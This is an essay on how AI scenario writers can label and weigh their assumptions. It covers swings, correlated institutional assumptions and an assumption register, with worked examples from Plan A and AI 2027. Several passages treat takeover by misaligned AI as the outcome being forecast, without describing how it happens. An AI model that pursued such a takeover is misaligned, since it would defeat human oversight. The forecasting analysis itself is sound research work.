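A label would have told Pethokoukis how much the forecasters' argument depended on the $45,000 figure. Choosing one would also have made the forecasters consider what depends on the dividend. They reject a complete shutdown of AI development partly because they expect the agreement behind it to break down, and Mowshowitz takes them to mean that people need some payout to keep supporting a deal. A large payment could therefore be load-bearing, though the exact sum may be a story detail.

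Some claims need separate labels for what the authors predict and what they recommend. Hamamoto notes that people outside the United States receive an average dividend of only $1,200 in 2032, which the authors call "a concession to political reality" and don't consider fair. That note separates their prediction that American voters would not share more from a recommendation they would otherwise have made. A similar note on the 2040 handover would have answered Ngo's question.

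Labels also stop authors from switching categories under criticism. Without labels, an author can answer a critic who calls an event unlikely by saying it was only a recommendation, and answer another who calls it undesirable by saying it was only realistic. Either reply may be fair by itself, but the author can't fairly use both to defend the same event.

### How much an assumption weighs

An author can show how much a conclusion depends on an assumption by reporting three probabilities: that the assumption holds, that the conclusion is true if the assumption holds, and that the conclusion is true if the assumption fails. The difference between the last two is the assumption's swing. Labels don't show this dependence, and the AI Futures Project concedes that a story doesn't either.

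Suppose a scenario concludes that a treaty will prevent a dangerous race. The conclusion has an 80 percent chance if inspectors get access to data centres and a 30 percent chance if they don't, so the swing is 50 points. If access has a 60 percent chance, the conclusion's overall chance is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

A reader who thinks inspectors have only a 30% chance of getting access would calculate 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%. Lowering the estimate of access by 30 points lowers the conclusion by 15, because the swing between 80% and 30% is 50 points, so each point of access changes the conclusion by half a point. If forecasters publish the swing, readers can use their own estimate of access without redoing the rest of the forecast.

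A large swing isn't enough to make an assumption worth watching, since the assumption may be almost certain to hold. If p is the assumption's probability, then learning whether it is true would move the conclusion by an average of

2 × p × (1 − p) × swing.

At a probability of 60 percent, the inspectors' access would move the conclusion by an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 50, or 24 points. At 95 percent, it would move the conclusion by less than 5 points. The swing measures how load-bearing an assumption is, and p × (1 − p) roughly measures how uncertain it is, so the formula combines the two columns of an assumption-based plan into one number.

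How much an assumption matters depends on the conclusion it supports. In the discussion of Krier's objections, a member of the Plan A team wrote that total research transparency, the rule that companies publish nearly all their AI research, is not load-bearing because the plan could work with looser rules. But *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* relies on that transparency to rebut the charge that a small elite would decide which research to allow, arguing that anyone could inspect the evidence. The rule may therefore matter little for delaying superintelligence but a great deal for preventing governments from abusing their new powers.

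The Plan A team has published numbers that readers can use to calculate a swing. The table shows what Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates would happen if the United States attempted each plan starting in early 2029. It also shows the range of odds that five authors gave for each plan. Hamamoto took both sets of figures from a supplement.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that this plan happens |
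|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan A has a swing of 47 points compared with Plan D. But a race is only one of the alternatives to Plan A. The other four plans average about 35 percent when weighted by the midpoints of their odds, which lowers the swing to about 37 points. An author who reports a swing therefore has to state what would happen instead of the plan.

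The authors also disagree about how much Plan A would improve on a race. Their estimates for Plan A range from 70 to 81 percent, but for a race they range from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Ryan Greenblatt). The gap between the two estimates is therefore between 15 and 26 points for Greenblatt and between 60 and 71 for Kokotajlo. A reader who saw only the team's recommendation would not know that one author thinks choosing Plan A over a race matters at least twice as much as another does.

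### When institutional assumptions fail together

If a scenario needs five independent assumptions to hold, and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

Assumptions about institutions are rarely independent, though. The same president may have to sign a treaty, fund the inspectors and persuade Congress. A frightening accident would make several governments more willing to act, and a financial crisis could cut all their budgets.

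To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 75 percent chance that governments take AI seriously. If they do, each of the five assumptions has a 95 percent chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 35 percent chance. Each assumption still has an overall chance of 80 percent, since 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%. But the chance that all five hold is now

0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 58%.

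Both the scenario and complete failure are much more likely than simple multiplication would indicate. The probability of complete failure rises from 0.03 percent to about 3 percent. A backup that relies on the same government therefore gives less protection than it seems to. For example, a national regulator is a poor hedge against a treaty's failure if both depend on one president's interest in AI.

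If one assumption fails, the others also become much less likely to hold. When the first of the five fails, the chance that governments take AI seriously drops from 75 to 19 percent, and the chance that each remaining assumption holds drops from 80 to about 46 percent. If the assumptions were independent, that second figure would have stayed at 80 percent. The author should therefore list "governments take AI seriously" as a separate assumption with its own signpost.

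Some institutional assumptions instead make each other less likely. For example, bypassing the Senate can let a president make a deal faster, but makes the deal less likely to last. The chance of a deal that is both quick and lasting is then lower than the product of the two separate probabilities.

Authors also have to state what their percentages mean. If each 80 percent estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying the five estimates correctly gives 33 percent, however strongly the steps are connected. If the estimates don't assume this, the author needs to work out how the steps are related before combining them.

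### What forecasters already do

Scenario writers need a rule close to one that American intelligence analysts already follow. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for the analysts' reports, requires them to state an assumption explicitly when an argument hinges on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence. They must also explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgement. Their reports cover foreign governments much more than their own, because they generally leave judgements of American policy to others. An AI scenario that followed the directive would have to cover the American government as thoroughly as the Chinese government.

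Hannah Kosow, who studies scenario methods at the University of Stuttgart, uses traceability as a criterion, meaning that an outsider should be able to follow how the writers got from their assumptions to the finished scenario. The Centre for Future Generations mostly meets this standard by publishing a record of its methods, though readers can't trace what the writers added while drafting, such as the ban on open models in "Plateau". Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who developed the scenarios, present them as a way to see how assumptions about technical progress and concentrated power lead to different policy problems. Institutions appear in the record only as a US–China race and a possible treaty.

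Other forecasters multiply the probabilities of separate steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten necessary steps and estimated each one's probability given the steps before it. Five concern technology and production, and their combined probability is about 1.1 percent. The other five require that certain events not derail progress. These events include regulation and war, each of which is given a 70 percent chance of not doing so. Including all ten steps lowers the estimate to 0.4 percent. Readers can therefore see that institutions are in the calculation but hardly affect the result, since removing every possible derailment would raise the estimate by less than a percentage point.

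AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that the technical figures are out of date, but the layout is still a good model. Its one known bias is that a long list of necessary steps lowers any estimate, and lowers it too far if the list omits other routes to the same result. A treaty scenario could have the same fault if it required a Senate vote and ignored executive agreements.

Forecasting websites sometimes ask conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be with and without a treaty between the United States and China. The two answers give a swing directly, but it can mislead. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious AI accident, and governments sign a treaty in 60 percent of cases after an accident and in 10 percent of cases without one. The treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 30 percent if there has been an accident, and from 10 to 5 percent if there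 hasn't. Accurate forecasts would then put the risk at about 26 percent with a treaty and 22 percent without one, so the treaty would appear to raise the risk, because most treaties follow accidents.

The treaty helps in both cases, but an accurate forecaster would put the risk at 26 percent in worlds with a treaty and 22 percent in worlds without one, because governments mostly sign treaties in the more dangerous worlds. The swing makes the treaty look harmful. The negation test avoids this error because the auditor keeps the earlier part of the story fixed and changes only the treaty. Authors who take a swing from conditional forecasts should check what else differs between the two sets of worlds.

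Conditional trees organise questions by how their answers would change a forecast. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three people with excellent forecasting records, and collected 75 questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. Other skilled forecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the questions due to be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Trees can include any government action with a clear date. They are less suited to questions about what governments are able to do, because forecasters can easily check whether a state has signed a treaty but not whether its inspectors are competent.

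Interactive models let readers change the assumptions. Anthropic's economic scenario explorer calculates growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030 from a few settings, mainly the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the results, which are meant for comparing assumptions. None of the main settings represents an institution. The results would reflect a regulator keeping AI out of hospitals for five years only if the reader knew to slow adoption. A separate setting for regulatory delay would make that assumption visible.

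### An assumption register

An author could combine the best of these practices in a one-page register, with a row for each of the five or ten assumptions that matter most. The example below has one row for Plan A and one for *AI 2027*. The conclusions are that no misaligned AI takes over in Plan A and that one does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

| Claim | Where used | Probability | Swing | Signpost | Reviewer |
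|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US–China deal lasts ten years without collapsing or seriously weakening | Plan A, every chapter from 2030 | 52% | 27 points (85% if it lasts, 58% if not) | A government turns inspectors away from a declared data centre | A former arms inspector |
| Congress and the courts do not restrain OpenBrain before Agent-4's successor is running | *AI 2027*, October and November 2027 | 90% | 50 points (90% if they don't, 40% if they do) | A court order or new law stops work on a model | A former congressional aide |

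The probability in the Plan A row follows from the authors' estimate that the deal will fail, which Friedman gives more exactly as 48 percent. The swing needs some arithmetic. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. If that describes a deal that lasts, such a deal has an 85 percent chance of success. For the overall figure to equal Lifland's 72 percent, a deal that fails must then leave a 58 percent chance:

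0.52 × 85% + 0.48 × 58% ≈ 72%.

Filling in this row shows that Lifland's figure and the estimate of the deal's decline are consistent only if a failed deal is much better than no deal. Even if a lasting deal made success certain, a failed one would have to leave at least a 42 percent chance of success to produce Lifland's total, well above the 25 percent for a race with no deal. This could be true, since researchers would have had several more years to work on alignment. But Davidson's argument about accumulated chips suggests the opposite, because a race that resumed in the late 2030s would be much faster. The estimates may also define failure differently, and a register would require forecasters to state their definitions.

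All the numbers in the *AI 2027* row are rough guesses for a reader who accepts the story up to the leak. The assumption in this row has a larger swing than the one in the Plan A row. But by the formula above, it would move its conclusion by an average of only 9 points, compared with about 13 for Plan A, because Congress and the courts are unlikely to act within a few weeks. If the same events took two years and the assumption's probability fell to 60 percent, the average would rise to 24 points, and the row would deserve more attention than the Plan A row.

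Each row also needs a date, because estimates and scenarios change. Kokotajlo was asked on Lawfare's podcast *The Scaling Laws* why he had changed his estimate of Plan A's chance of adoption, and Hamamoto found corrections to the scenario's website as late as 23 September 2026.

Reviewers should record their own probability next to the author's, not just approve the row. The AI Futures Project came close to this with Ngo's essay, but a register would show such disagreements beside the claims they concern. Readers could also contribute. Mowshowitz mentions *Common Notes on Plan A*, in which Nathan Young tries to attach readers' corrections to the scenario itself.

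### False precision

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no comparable past events to count, no accepted theory from which to calculate the odds, and no way to test their skill on events that happen once or never. They think the resulting numbers make guesses look like measurements. A 2022 forecasting tournament supports their argument, since the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, the median forecaster with an outstanding record put it at 0.38 percent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

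This is a strong objection to the conclusions in the register's swing column. It applies less to many institutional assumptions, because there are past treaties, court orders and changes of leader to learn from. In 2018, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues showed that rounding forecasters' estimates on geopolitical questions into a few broad categories made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information. But most of those questions resolved within about a year, so the finding gives little support to a precise estimate of a treaty's condition in 2036.

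A register often doesn't need precise estimates. In the formula for average movement, 2 × p × (1 − p) is 0.42 when p is 30 percent and 0.5 when p is 50 percent, so an author who can't decide between the two will rank the assumption in nearly the same place. Precision matters more near certainty, where changing p from 90 to 97 percent cuts the result by two thirds. Authors can give ranges, check whether the order of the rows changes, and spend their time on the estimates that change it. The same check supports Plan A's claim that its recommendation doesn't depend on exact figures, since even Greenblatt's estimates favour Plan A over a race by at least 15 points.

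Replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the imprecision. In 1951, American analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

### Reach and unread supplements

A story full of labels may attract fewer readers. This matters to the AI Futures Project because millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President J. D. Vance, as Rodriguez and Cox note. Nobody seems to have tested how much labels would reduce a scenario's audience. Authors could limit the loss by putting labels in the margin or letting online readers turn them on and off. Some of a scenario's reach may also come from people mistaking a hope for a prediction.

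Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss Plan A won't read it and will remember about five points: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the chips, threaten to destroy them, and expect rapid change regardless. None of these points indicates whether the deal is likely, so the most important label belongs in the title and the first sentence. The AI Futures Project tried to put it in the title, saying it chose the name "Plan A" because the scenario is a recommendation. But the title also includes "2040", which makes the scenario look like a forecast. *AI 2027* had the same problem with its date, and one of its authors later accepted that the first release should have made their uncertainty about timing clearer.

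Even fewer people read supplements than the scenarios they support, and those who do can misread them. The first version of Hamamoto's guide described 42 percent as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts the plan, and the team put the chance of the plan happening at 3 to 15 percent. Hamamoto corrected this after rereading the supplements more than two months later. A register that printed both numbers side by side would make this mistake less likely.

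Supplements are still useful to critics. Krier objected to particular appendices, and Friedman found in the project's own assessment of verification that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track. Many more people will read such critics than the supplements themselves. For other readers, the register has to be short and come before the story. An author can check whether it works by giving the first page to ten people who haven't seen the scenario, then asking them which events the author expects to happen and which one would most weaken the conclusion if it didn't happen.
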